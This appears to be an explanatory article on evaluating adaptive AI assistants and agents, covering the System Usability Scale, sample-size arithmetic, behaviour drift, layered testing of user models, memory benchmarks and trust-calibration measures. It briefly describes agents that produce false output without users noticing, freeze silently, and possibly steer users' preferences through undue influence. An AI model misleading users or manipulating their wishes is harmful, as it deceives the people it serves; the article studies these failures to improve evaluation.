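# Usability evaluation for adaptive AI systems: undue influence, behaviour drift and user trust calibration

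## What does a usability test measure, and what does it assume about the system?

Usability evaluation examines whether people can do what they set out to do with a product, how much time and effort it takes them, and how they feel about it afterwards. Its standard methods developed around the office software of the 1980s and 1990s: evaluators give users tasks, watch what happens and hand out a questionnaire at the end. Evaluators now apply the same methods to chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. These systems can give different answers to the same question. Many are adaptive, meaning that their behaviour changes with data about the user or the situation, and their providers keep changing them after release. They can also influence the beliefs and wishes of the people who judge them.

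The reference definition of usability comes from ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed in 2023. It defines usability as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. Efficiency relates the results to the resources used, such as time, effort and money. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet that person's needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users and their goals, tasks, resources and surroundings.

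On this definition, usability is an outcome of use, not a property of the product alone. In *SUS*, a 2013 retrospective on the questionnaire he invented, Brooke gives the example of the Unix command line, whose two-letter commands many people would call unusable. But the computer scientists of the early 1970s worked on noisy teletypes that printed ten characters a second, and a wordier interface would have been worse for them. A usability result therefore applies to a particular combination of people, tasks, setting and system, and holds only as long as that combination stays the same.

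### An ordinary test

In the mid-1980s, Brooke ran usability tests at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Half a dozen customers would visit and, one at a time, work through tasks on DEC's office system in a laboratory with a one-way mirror and video cameras. Each session lasted 25 to 30 minutes, including briefing and debriefing. The tests had to produce numbers because engineering managers wanted proof that a change to the interface was worth including in the next release.

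The format has changed little since. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, tested two commercial AI agents, OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus, with 31 people who were new to such tools. Each person joined an hour-long video call and made two attempts at tasks from a set of three: plan a three-day holiday, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or decide how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. They had 20 minutes per attempt and thought aloud as they worked. The interviewer answered questions about the interface only if the tool seemed broken. Participants also filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

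An evaluator usually records completion, time, errors and opinion in a session like this. Task completion is a proxy for effectiveness. It is easy to score when the task has a right answer, such as changing a password, but harder when the task is making a slide deck, so Shome and colleagues asked for slides that participants would be willing to present themselves. Time on task, often together with a count of retries, is a proxy for efficiency, and the questionnaire covers satisfaction.

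Errors are harder to classify. ISO defines a *use error* as something the user does, or fails to do, that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It notes that users may be unaware of a use error, and that a system malfunction does not count as one. The distinction is clear enough for a word processor but less clear for an AI system. One participant in the agent study noticed that Manus had listed courses that did not exist. If a less careful person had put one of those courses in the plan and declared the task finished, an evaluator could have recorded this as a malfunction, since the output was false, or as a use error, since the user failed to check it. If nobody in the room had known that the course was fictitious, the evaluator would have recorded a completed task and no error.

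### The System Usability Scale

Brooke's System Usability Scale (SUS) is one of the most common questionnaires for ending a usability test. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and even-numbered ones are unfavourable ("I found the system very cumbersome to use"). Brooke's team started with 50 candidate statements and had 20 colleagues use them to rate two systems, one very easy to use and one almost impossible. The team kept ten statements whose ratings correlated with one another.

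For a favourable statement the evaluator subtracts 1 from the answer, and for an unfavourable one subtracts the answer from 5. Each statement then contributes between 0 and 4 points, and the evaluator multiplies the sum by 2.5. With *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ for the ten answers:

SUS = 2.5 × [(*x*₁ − 1) + (5 − *x*₂) + (*x*₃ − 1) + … + (5 − *x*₁₀)]

Brooke describes the multiplier, which has no statistical purpose, as a marketing strategy inside DEC, where managers were more likely to understand a scale from 0 to 100 than one from 10 to 50. But people mistake the resulting scores for percentages. The average product scores 68, so a 70 is middling.

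Statement 6 reads, "I thought there was too much inconsistency in this system." Inconsistency is a defect in fixed software, as when the same key saves a file in one window and closes it in another, but an adaptive system is meant to change some of its behaviour. An assistant may give a beginner a page of explanation in week one and two lines in week four, because the beginner has learned. A user who noticed this change and liked it could agree with the statement, because the system did behave inconsistently, or disagree, because it was not *too much*. A user who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gives the system a score of 75. If the same user answers 5 to statement 6, the score drops to 67.5, which is just below average, and the score does not show whether the adaptation helped.

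An evaluator can leave the statement out and multiply the remaining sum by 100/36. Across 9,156 questionnaires from industrial studies and surveys, this changed the mean score by only 0.04 points. That result depends on the ten answers being correlated, which may not hold when a system adapts. The problem also affects other statements.

Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, reviewed four of their own laboratory studies of in-car assistants and image generators. In one of the in-car studies, follow-up interviews revealed that SUS ratings often reflected hallucinations (plausible but false output), delays or unexpected variation in the answers, rather than the interface design the researchers had hoped to measure. They did not quantify the effect, so nobody can subtract it from a score. ISO's definition covers the whole system, and users have to live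 with an assistant's delays and false answers. The ratings may therefore be fair as a verdict on the product, but they are close to useless for a designer deciding whether to move a button.

Brooke did not intend the System Usability Scale to diagnose problems. When a score was low, he watched the videotapes of the sessions at DEC to find out why. A recording of an AI session is less helpful than those tapes were, because it shows one run of a system that might have responded differently to the same request.

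### How many people to test

Usability tests are small, and there is an argument for keeping them so. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted data from 11 studies and found that the discovery of problems follows a regular curve as the number of users grows. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, turned the curve into a rule of thumb. If a problem shows up for any one user with probability *p*, then that user misses it with probability 1 − *p*. A group of *n* users, each independent of the others, all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them runs into it is

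1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nielsen found that the probability *p* of a single user revealing a given problem averaged 31% over many projects. At that rate, the probability that five users all miss the problem is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so at least one of them finds it about 84% of the time. Further users mostly rediscover what the first five found, so Nielsen advised spending the money on several small tests instead of one large one.

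The five-user rule has long been criticised for reasons unrelated to AI. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* disputes its assumption that users differ little in the problems they reveal, and considers its value for *p* optimistic. After re-examining older test data, the paper finds that the formula can hold for the number of problems found but still mislead about which ones are frequent or severe. Random groups of five drawn from a larger pool of test users have found between 55% and 99% of the known problems. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* limits the rule to obvious problems, those that affect more than a third of users, and says that an evaluator who changes the users or the tasks has to start over.

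For rare faults the arithmetic is brutal:

| Share of sessions with the fault | Chance that five sessions show it | Sessions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for *n*. For a fault that occurs in 2% of sessions, ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 gives 148.3, which rounds up to 149 sessions. The agent study by Shome and colleagues, large for its kind, had 62 task attempts. With that many attempts, the chance of seeing such a fault at least once would have been about 71%.

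In conventional software, a rare problem often sits in a rarely visited part of the system, so the evaluator can write a task that sends every participant there. No task can reliably trigger a false answer that turns up at random in 2% of sessions. The formula also counts every appearance of a fault, including those nobody notices. If half of the people who meet a 2% fault overlook it, the evaluator needs 299 sessions instead of 149, the same number as for a 1% fault. If the provider replaces the model after session 80, MeasuringU's warning about starting over applies equally, because *p* describes the system before the replacement.

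### Four assumptions

The tasks, questionnaire and sample size of a usability test rest on four assumptions: that the system is stable, that its errors are visible, that the user's goals and judgement are independent of it, and that more trust is better. None of these was ever quite true of conventional software, but they were close enough that evaluators could ignore the difference.

A usability test result is useful because it predicts what later users will experience, which it can do only if the system stays the same. Questionnaires also depend on this stability. *UX in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that most of them assume test-retest reliability, meaning that a person who rates the same system twice should give about the same score. If the system has changed between the two ratings, a different score may be accurate.

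An evaluator needs to distinguish three reasons why AI systems vary. The first is random output. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so two people can type the same request into an unchanged system and get different answers. Repeating the request many times will show how much the answers vary. The second is adaptation to the user. A shopping assistant that has learned a customer's size and budget will keep answering her differently from a newcomer, and an average of the two would not describe either person's experience. The third is change by the provider. OpenAI has folded Operator into its ChatGPT Agent since the tests by Shome and colleagues, so anyone who repeats their study will be testing a different product. If a change arrives halfway through a study, some participants will use a different system from the others, possibly without the evaluator knowing. *Behaviour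 drift* means any change over time in how a system responds to comparable inputs, whether or not anyone intended it.

In practice, the causes mix. In *Beyond the Interface*, Mafi, Maleki and colleagues (2026) built a video surveillance system in which staff mark each alert as right or wrong. These marks feed back into the model's training, so one guard's marks change the alerts that colleagues see later. They argue that an unexpected change in the system's behaviour can undermine trust even when the system has become more accurate. If so, a usability test could record an improvement in accuracy as a fault.

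The same system shows how errors can go unnoticed. On test footage that contained 40 real events, it raised 41 alerts, of which 11 were false, and it missed 10 events. A guard who checks the alerts will find the 11 false ones, but nothing in the guard's session would reveal the 10 missed events. Conventional software also fails silently at times, but its typical failures (a dead link, an error message, a form that refuses to submit) stop the user, and the evaluator can see that. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 14 of 31 participants met at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without a message when this happened. Many users did not notice that anything had gone wrong, and others blamed their own computer or themselves. Yet the mean SUS scores for the six pairings of agent and task ranged from 69.8 to 90.6,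 all above the average of 68. The participants were novices and the tasks deliberately simple, so novelty may explain some of that goodwill. It is still hard to read those scores as evidence that a questionnaire can detect errors.

Invisible errors matter because of *reliance*, the observable behaviour of acting on a system's output. A user may rely on output without trusting it, for example by pasting an unchecked answer into a report when in a hurry. If the answer is wrong, a test that scores only completion and time will still record a fast success.

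ISO's definition refers to specified goals, which an evaluator sets before the session starts. The user then judges how well the system served those goals. Unlike a spreadsheet, an AI agent may change what the user wants during the session. In the $2,000 task, participants asked an agent to help them decide what was worth wanting, and then rated the help. If the agent had steered someone from a language course to a coding course, that person's satisfaction with the plan would rest on a preference the agent helped to form. Much influence of this kind is harmless, and people often seek it, for example to learn about courses they had never heard of. *Undue influence* is the narrower category of influence on beliefs, choices or preferences that bypasses or weakens a person's own reasoning. An ordinary test cannot detect either kind because it doesn't record what participants believed or wanted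 beforehand.

Usability tests also assume that trust is good and that a better design earns more of it. *Trust* is a user's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal under uncertainty. Statement 9 of the SUS, "I felt very confident using the system", adds up to ten points to the score, and more confidence always adds more. Confidence in using a tool is different from trust in its answers, but respondents have little reason to separate them. For a calculator the distinction hardly matters, because the answers are right. When a system is right nine times in ten, a user who trusts it completely will also accept the wrong answer, and one who distrusts it will reject nine right ones. Evaluators need separate measures of whether trust matches reliability, and a satisfaction score may even rise while users do worse.

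### What the standards bodies have done

ISO recognised several of these difficulties before chatbots were in general use. Its technical report *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO/TR 9241-810, 2020) covers robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems. The scope expressly includes software agents that tailor a system to a user's behaviour or task without the user's input, from personalised adverts to interfaces that respond to the user's mental state. The report sorts the issues into six categories, with separate categories for a system's effects on a human and the interaction between the two. That separation is useful because a person can interact smoothly with a system that does them no good, and a test of the interaction alone would miss this. The report concludes that ergonomics will have to do more, work with new disciplines and perhaps find new tools and methods, but it leaves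 solutions to future standards.

In his slides *Evolution of Human Factors standards*, Jonathan Earthy, who chaired the ISO subcommittee responsible for the series, describes a development from automatic systems to intelligent agents and lists the relationships people might have with them. Some are familiar from tools, such as augmenting a human capability or controlling something from a distance. Others make sense only for an agent: teaming up for a common goal, symbiosis, influence on human behaviour, and a "parasitic" relationship in which the human is a source of data. He asks whether the *context of use* turns into a "context of co-existence", and wants human-centred design to become more dynamic so that it can take account of agents that learn. These are slide headings with little argument, but the question about context concerns a basic concept in ISO 9241-11, because an evaluator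 can write down a context of use before a test, while a relationship develops during it.

Software engineers have instead extended their list of product qualities. ISO/IEC 25059, first published in 2023, adapts the general quality models for software to AI systems. National bodies voted from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026 on a draft second edition, which the European standards committee CEN circulated as *Software engineering* (2025). The draft's main changes are an added model for AI services, a new sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability and alignment with newer versions of the parent standards. In June 2026, ISO's status page for the project, *Software engineering*, still listed the draft as being at the close of voting. CEN forecasts publication in July 2027, and the 2023 edition remains in force until the new one is published.

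Four of the qualities are relevant to a usability test. *User controllability* is the degree to which a user can appropriately intervene in an AI system's functioning in good time. *Intervenability* is the degree to which an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or a hazard. *Transparency* is the degree to which the people concerned receive appropriate information about the system, such as its design goals and assumptions. *Functional adaptability* is the degree to which the system can accurately learn from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use what it learned in later predictions.

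The standard includes a warning, unusual in a quality standard, that more functional adaptability is not always better. Greater adaptability generally improves results, but in some systems it can make unhelpful outcomes more likely because the system builds on its own previous choices. An evaluator therefore cannot score adaptation by its amount and has to find out how it affected the person in the session.

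User controllability is easier to include in an ordinary test. An evaluator can ask participants to stop an agent mid-task and time how long they take to work out how. In the study by Shome and colleagues, several participants asked for this kind of control unprompted, including one who wanted a pause button for when the agent went "off the rails".

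## How can evaluators find out which part of an adaptive system fails its users?

Timing how long users take to stop an AI agent does not explain why they wanted to stop it. In an adaptive system, the cause may lie several steps before anything the user sees. Suppose a database administrator uses a chat assistant whose memory stores facts about her for use in later conversations. While writing a guide for new staff, she asks it to explain a command to someone who has never used a database. The assistant wrongly records that she is a beginner. A week later, she asks why a query has slowed down, and the assistant gives her a short, friendly explanation of what a query is.

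An ordinary usability test would record a slow or failed task and a poor questionnaire score. A designer who saw only those results might well rewrite the explanations, even though a real beginner would have been happy with them.

### Testing one layer at a time

*Layered evaluation* divides adaptation into steps, called layers, and tests each one separately. *Usability Engineering Methods for Interactive Intelligent Systems* (Spaulding and Weber, 2009) describes a version with three layers: how the system gathers and interprets data about the user, how accurate its stored picture of the user (the *user model*) is, and how well it uses that model. A finer division has five layers. The evaluator gives each layer correct input and checks the output before the next layer can act on it.

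| Layer | What the evaluator tests | Method | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting input | Whether the log matches what happened | Compare the log with a screen recording | A colleague's messages on a shared account count as hers |
| Interpreting input | Whether the system draws the right meaning from a correct log | Ask users what they meant by particular requests | A request for a simple text counts as a sign of ignorance |
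| Modelling the user and situation | Whether the stored profile is true and up to date | Compare it with a skills test or the user's own account | One message outweighs years of expert questions |
| Deciding on an adaptation | Whether the planned change suits a correct profile | Write the profile by hand and ask users or experts what they would choose | The assistant simplifies the statistics for a statistician who is new to databases |
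| Applying the adaptation | Whether people can understand, use and control the result | Run a usability test with the right adaptation already chosen | The simplified answer omits a warning that the command deletes data |

In the administrator's case, collection passes because the log contains her exact request. Interpretation fails because the assistant treated a request made for other people as evidence about her. To test the modelling layer, the evaluator corrects that interpretation by hand and rechecks the profile. If "beginner" disappears, the error came from interpretation. But if the log also contains forty of her questions about index tuning, modelling is also at fault, since one message should not have outweighed them. The decision to simplify was right for the profile, and the simplified answer was clear and correct. Rewriting the answer would leave the false profile in place.

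A single overall score cannot show which layer is failing. If each of the five layers is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the user gets a suitable answer in 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of cases. Four perfect layers and one that is right 77% of the time give the same result. Errors in one layer can also hide errors in another. If an assistant ignores its user profiles when it answers, a false profile does no visible harm. Scores may therefore fall after someone fixes the decision layer, because the assistant starts to act on the false profile.

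Evaluators can test the later layers before engineers have built the earlier ones by using the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the unfinished software. The effects of long use are harder to simulate. Spaulding and Weber warn that a learning system may offer little or no net benefit at first, while some of its side effects appear only after long use. They cite a 1994 study of a calendar assistant whose accuracy rose over several months but sometimes fell temporarily. When evaluators don't have months for a test, they suggest asking users to state their preferences at the start. But this gives the system a finished user model, so the test skips the layers where the administrator's trouble began.

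An adaptive system can fail its users even when every layer works as intended. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) describes experiments with menus that predicted which item people would need next. Accurate menus made people faster but left them less aware of the program's other features, and a follow-up study found that high accuracy also hurt performance on new tasks. Findlater and Gajos recommend testing which features people recognise, alongside speed and satisfaction. An assistant that gives a beginner only beginner's answers could have a similar effect, though these studies tested menus.

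### Compared with what?

Evaluators can test whether adaptation helps by switching it off and comparing the two versions, but this favours the adaptive version because designers build the rest of the product around adaptation. An assistant that learns how much its users know may have no setting for the level of detail and may not ask about it at the start. With memory off, the administrator would have to explain who she is in every conversation. If the adaptive version does better, it has done better than a product that nobody would have designed. A version designed from the start not to adapt, with a menu for choosing the level of detail, would make a fairer comparison. However, it would cost more and would differ from the adaptive version in more than adaptation.

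The problem is smaller when adaptation only adds something. In their survey of adaptive menus, Findlater and Gajos distinguish designs that move the predicted items from designs that copy them to a separate area. Moving items disturbs the layout people have learned. One such menu changed its layout only once during a study and outperformed a fixed menu, but a similar menu that could change after every selection slowed people down. Copying leaves the familiar menu intact, so users can ignore the predictions, and the product is still complete when they are switched off. A chat assistant normally shows only the adapted answer, so its users have no original to fall back on and often cannot know that one existed.

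Tests of language models use a similar comparison. *Evoking User Memory* (2026) compares its retrieval method with a "zero memory" condition, in which the model has no information about the user, and a "full context" condition, in which it receives the entire history. Zero memory has the same weakness as the switched-off assistant. Full context is more useful for locating a fault because no retrieval step can leave out evidence. If the model still gives the administrator a beginner's answer, better retrieval alone is unlikely to help.

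An average over users can mislead even when the baseline is fair. Findlater and Gajos describe a system that adjusted an interface's layout to each person's motor abilities. In a study with 17 participants, people with and without motor impairments were faster with their personalised layouts. Those with impairments strongly preferred these layouts, while the others, who had gained less speed, preferred the look of the original.

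### Accurate or predictable?

Evaluators can also compare adaptive versions with one another. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues did this in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008) to settle a common design dispute over whether a simple rule that users can follow is better than a more accurate algorithm that they cannot. They modified Microsoft Word by adding a toolbar that always held eight buttons copied from the ordinary menus. It sat far enough away that people had to look over to check it. The 23 participants saw a picture of a button, then had to find and click it, 60 times in each of four conditions.

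The toolbar held the right button either 50% or 70% of the time. In the predictable conditions, it showed the eight most recently used buttons, a rule most participants worked out. In the other conditions, its contents changed at random to simulate an algorithm nobody can understand. The researchers fixed the task order and the random toolbar's contents in advance so that accuracy stayed the same whether or not the toolbar was predictable.

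| Toolbar | Time for the set | Used when it held the right button | Frustrating (1–7) | Felt in control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 s | 69% | 4.23 | 3.19 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 s | 89% | 2.55 | 4.27 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 s | 73% | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 s | 84% | 2.73 | 5.05 |

Higher accuracy saved about 20 seconds per set, while predictability had no significant effect on speed or on how often participants used the toolbar. Predictability did make them feel more in control, by about as much as accuracy did. Participants found the random toolbar at 70% accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one at 50%, and they finished sooner with it. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use.

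Gajos and colleagues concluded that a large gain in accuracy may be worth some loss of predictability. That is reasonable for toolbars, where the user can see at once whether the button is there and loses only a moment if it isn't. Participants estimated the accuracy of the two settings at 50% and 69% on average, which was almost exactly right. The administrator cannot see what a simplified answer leaves out, so she cannot track accuracy in this way, and the finding may not apply to her.

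Accuracy and predictability are hard to separate. In an earlier study that Findlater and Gajos discuss, the system highlighted random items whenever its prediction was wrong, so the less accurate versions may also have seemed less predictable. Findlater and Gajos add frequency of change as a third property. A list of recently used items, for instance, is easy to understand but may change with every click.

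### Inspection against guidelines

A cheaper method, *heuristic evaluation*, needs no users. A few specialists check an interface against a list of rules and note where it breaks them. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known list for AI products. Its 18 guidelines are grouped by when they apply: when the user starts, during the interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time.

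Several of the guidelines bear on the administrator's case. Under guideline 11, the system should explain why it did what it did, and under guideline 17, it should provide global controls over what it monitors and how it behaves. Under guideline 14, "Update and adapt cautiously", designers should limit disruptive changes, so an abrupt switch from expert to beginner's answers would break it. Guideline 18 is to notify users when the system adds or updates capabilities, which covers changes made by the provider but not a new entry in one user's profile. Guideline 16 comes closer to covering such an entry, because under it the product should show how a user's action will affect its future behaviour. The administrator would have benefited from a line under her first request saying "I'll keep future answers simple", with a button to undo the change.

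The team at Microsoft collected 168 candidate guidelines from products, articles and research, and reduced them to 20. Eleven team members tried these out on 13 products or features, after which 18 remained. Then 49 design practitioners, recruited through mailing lists at one large software company, looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products. The team removed duplicates and examples based on misunderstandings, which left 785: 313 of a guideline applied, 277 of one violated, 89 neutral, and 106 where the guideline did not apply. Experts checked the final wording. For every guideline, participants found at least one product that applied or violated it in nearly all of the ten product categories.

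The study shows that the guidelines are relevant and mostly clear, but it did not measure whether people do better with products that follow them. The practitioners also disagreed. One found no social bias in a voice assistant, and another objected that its default female voice reinforced the stereotype of the secretary.

Inspection works least well when a system adapts slowly. Some participants said that guideline 14 was hard to judge in a single session, and nobody reported an example of it for the two activity trackers. Amershi and colleagues had also dropped a rule about being especially conservative at the beginning because their evaluators could not find it in any interface, though they thought it important for the underlying AI. That rule might have stopped an assistant from labelling someone a beginner after one message. The list therefore favours what an inspector can see, which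 is mostly the last layer. An inspector could notice that the administrator has no way to correct her profile, but would have to know her to notice that the profile is wrong.

Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page also offers the list as a planning tool, with a workbook for choosing which guidelines to apply first. Designers may need the most help with planning. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) studied users of a similar resource, the *People + AI Guidebook*, and found that they wanted more support in the early phase, when a team decides which problem to solve. Later inspections of how well a product adapts could miss that it should not adapt at all.

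### When one model does every step

Tests of memory in language models now use divisions similar to the old layers. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) uses two benchmarks because they test different abilities. LongMemEval tests whether an assistant can find facts from past conversations and keep them up to date, and PersonaMem tests whether it can use them to personalise an answer. PersonaMem contains more than 180 long histories and about 6,000 multiple-choice questions, according to *Tree-based Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Memory System* (2026). The questions cover seven abilities, including following how a preference changes and recalling why it changed. Memora, a benchmark from *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), also requires answers to avoid memories that are no longer valid.

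*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to layered evaluation. It uses 2,500 real conversation histories from a public set of chatbot logs and scores four steps separately: extracting facts about the user, updating them, retrieving the relevant one and using it in an answer. These steps correspond roughly to the last four layers. The benchmark does not test collection, because every model receives a ready-made transcript.

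Extraction was weak, especially for facts that users had only implied. GPT-4.1-mini found 55% of the facts that users stated directly and 0.3% of the implied ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger reasoning model, found 54% and 47%. The administrator's expertise is an implied fact if she has shown it only through her questions. Dedicated memory software found more facts but also stored many items that the annotators had not listed. One such system, EverMemOS, recovered 93% of the facts, but only 5% of what it stored matched anything on the annotators' list.

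More memory did not reliably produce better answers. With EverMemOS, GPT-4.1-mini applied users' known attributes correctly in 72% of cases, up from 41% without it. But all seven memory systems made the model worse at telling role-play apart from facts about the user, a mistake similar to treating the administrator as a beginner. In English, they also lowered its score for emotionally suitable replies from 2.79 out of 5 to 2.68 or lower. When the same model was given the correct memories by hand, the score rose to 3.21. This comparison uses the old layered technique to show that the fault lay in the memory systems, which did not supply the good memories that the model was able to use.

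Newer models have overtaken these ones from 2025, so the pattern of faults is more informative than the scores. The ranking is also doubtful because DeepSeek-V3.2, which came first in extraction by 0.002 points, graded the answers and drafted the memories that human annotators then checked. The annotators did not know the users, and from a transcript alone they might have mistaken the administrator for a beginner too. This problem grows as assistants draw on more sources. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) adds social media, calendars and location data, where much of the evidence about a person is implicit or out of date.

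An evaluator can separate the layers as long as the assistant keeps its memories in a store that the evaluator can read and edit. If one model receives the whole history and writes an answer, there is no stored profile to check. The evaluator can ask the model to describe the user, but the description may not match whatever shaped the answer. Testing extraction and use in separate exercises has a similar weakness, since a model that extracts facts well on request may not do so when answering a question.

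The remaining method is to change the input and compare the outputs. An evaluator can ask about the slow query twenty times with the administrator's request for a beginner's explanation in the history, and twenty times with that message deleted. The repetitions are necessary because the answers vary by chance. If the simple answers mostly disappear when the message is deleted, the message caused them. The model may have concluded from it that she is a beginner, or it may have copied the style of its own earlier answer. Adding a line in which she gives her job title would help to separate these explanations. If the answers stay simple, the more likely cause is copying, which correcting her profile would not fix.

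## How can we measure whether people trust a system as much as it deserves?

Repairing a faulty layer makes an adaptive system right more often, but it will still make mistakes, so its users have to decide whether to act on each answer. Researchers studied how well people make that decision long before chatbots, starting with autopilots and factory controls.

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) describes two ways people can rely on automation inappropriately. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, which can lead operators to monitor it badly. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers ignore how rare the danger is. If one flight in 1,000 has a fault, and a detector catches it but also sounds on 1% of healthy flights, about ten of every eleven alarms are false. A crew that learns to ignore the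 detector will eventually ignore a real fault, and whoever set the alarm bears much of the responsibility.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See collected cases of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See explain such failures partly by a mismatch between people's trust and what the automation can do. They use three terms to describe this mismatch.

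*Calibration* is how well trust corresponds to capability. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. Suppose a database administrator asks an assistant equal numbers of questions about indexes and software licences, and it is right on 95% of the index questions and 55% of the licence questions. If she expects it to be right 75% of the time on both topics, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average but 20 points too low for indexes and 20 points too high for licences. If she expects 77% on indexes and 73% on licences, she has begun to separate the two functions, but her resolution is poor because her trust differs by only 4 points when reliability differs by 40.

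### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust the system. In an experiment reported in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), people rated four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." The four ratings agreed well with one another. But nobody knows which point on a seven-point scale corresponds to a system that is right 86% of the time, so a mean rating of 4.4 cannot show whether people trusted the system too much or too little.

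Ratings are also a weak guide to what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a reliance questionnaire and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who drew on the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance on the AI, while those who drew on its explanations tended to report more.

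Lee and See offer a reason why trust ratings may not match reliance. In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Self-confidence also matters, because someone who trusts an assistant but trusts herself more will overrule it. A rating at the end of a session also sums up a series of decisions, some of which may have been good and others bad.

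*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids ratings by defining trust as reduced monitoring. An evaluator can count how often a user opens a cited source or reruns a calculation. This measure is practical, but people also stop checking when they are tired or busy, so less checking does not always mean more trust.

The most obvious behavioural measure is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the system's, but this can overstate reliance. If the administrator already believed that an index was missing and the assistant agrees, her final answer matches its advice even though she may not have relied on it.

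### Asking twice

Evaluators deal with this by asking the user to decide twice, first alone and then after seeing the AI's advice. The design comes from research on human advisers, where it is called the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them used this kind of design.

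The person's first answer, the system's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. The older approach to scoring, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, uses only the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues also use the first answer.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues |
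|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
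| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out |

In the last four rows, the AI confirms the user's initial answer. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person who gives the same answer twice relied on the system or on herself. The traditional view, by contrast, counts the bottom row as over-reliance, although the user was already wrong before the AI gave any advice.

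The four remaining rows yield two ratios. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which users switch to correct advice after a wrong first answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share in which they keep a correct first answer against wrong advice:

RAIR = switches to correct advice ÷ cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR = correct answers kept ÷ cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

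Suppose a group of users answers 200 yes-or-no questions. In 60 cases they start out wrong and the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's answer in 45 of them, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 45/60 = 0.75. In 40 cases they start out right and the AI is wrong, and they keep their answer in 18, so relative self-reliance (RSR) is 18/40 = 0.45. In the other 100 cases the users and the AI agree, and the users keep their answer, which is right 90 times.

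The group's final accuracy is (45 + 18 + 90)/200, or 76.5%, which is higher than that of the users alone (65%) or the AI alone (75%). Reporting only this figure would make the result look like a success and leave out the 22 correct answers that users gave up because of wrong advice. The table compares this group, labelled "willing", with two others that face the same questions and advice.

| Group | RAIR | RSR | Final answer matches AI | Final accuracy |
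|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 45/60 = 0.75 | 18/40 = 0.45 | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Wary | 27/60 = 0.45 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| Random | 40/60 = 0.67 | 13/40 = 0.33 | 83.5% | 71.5% |

The willing and wary groups are equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. The willing and random groups agree with the AI equally often, but the random group switches in two-thirds of disagreements whether the advice is right or wrong. With two possible answers, people who switch regardless of the advice's quality have ratios that add up to about 1. The willing group's sum of 1.20 shows that its members can partly tell good advice from bad.

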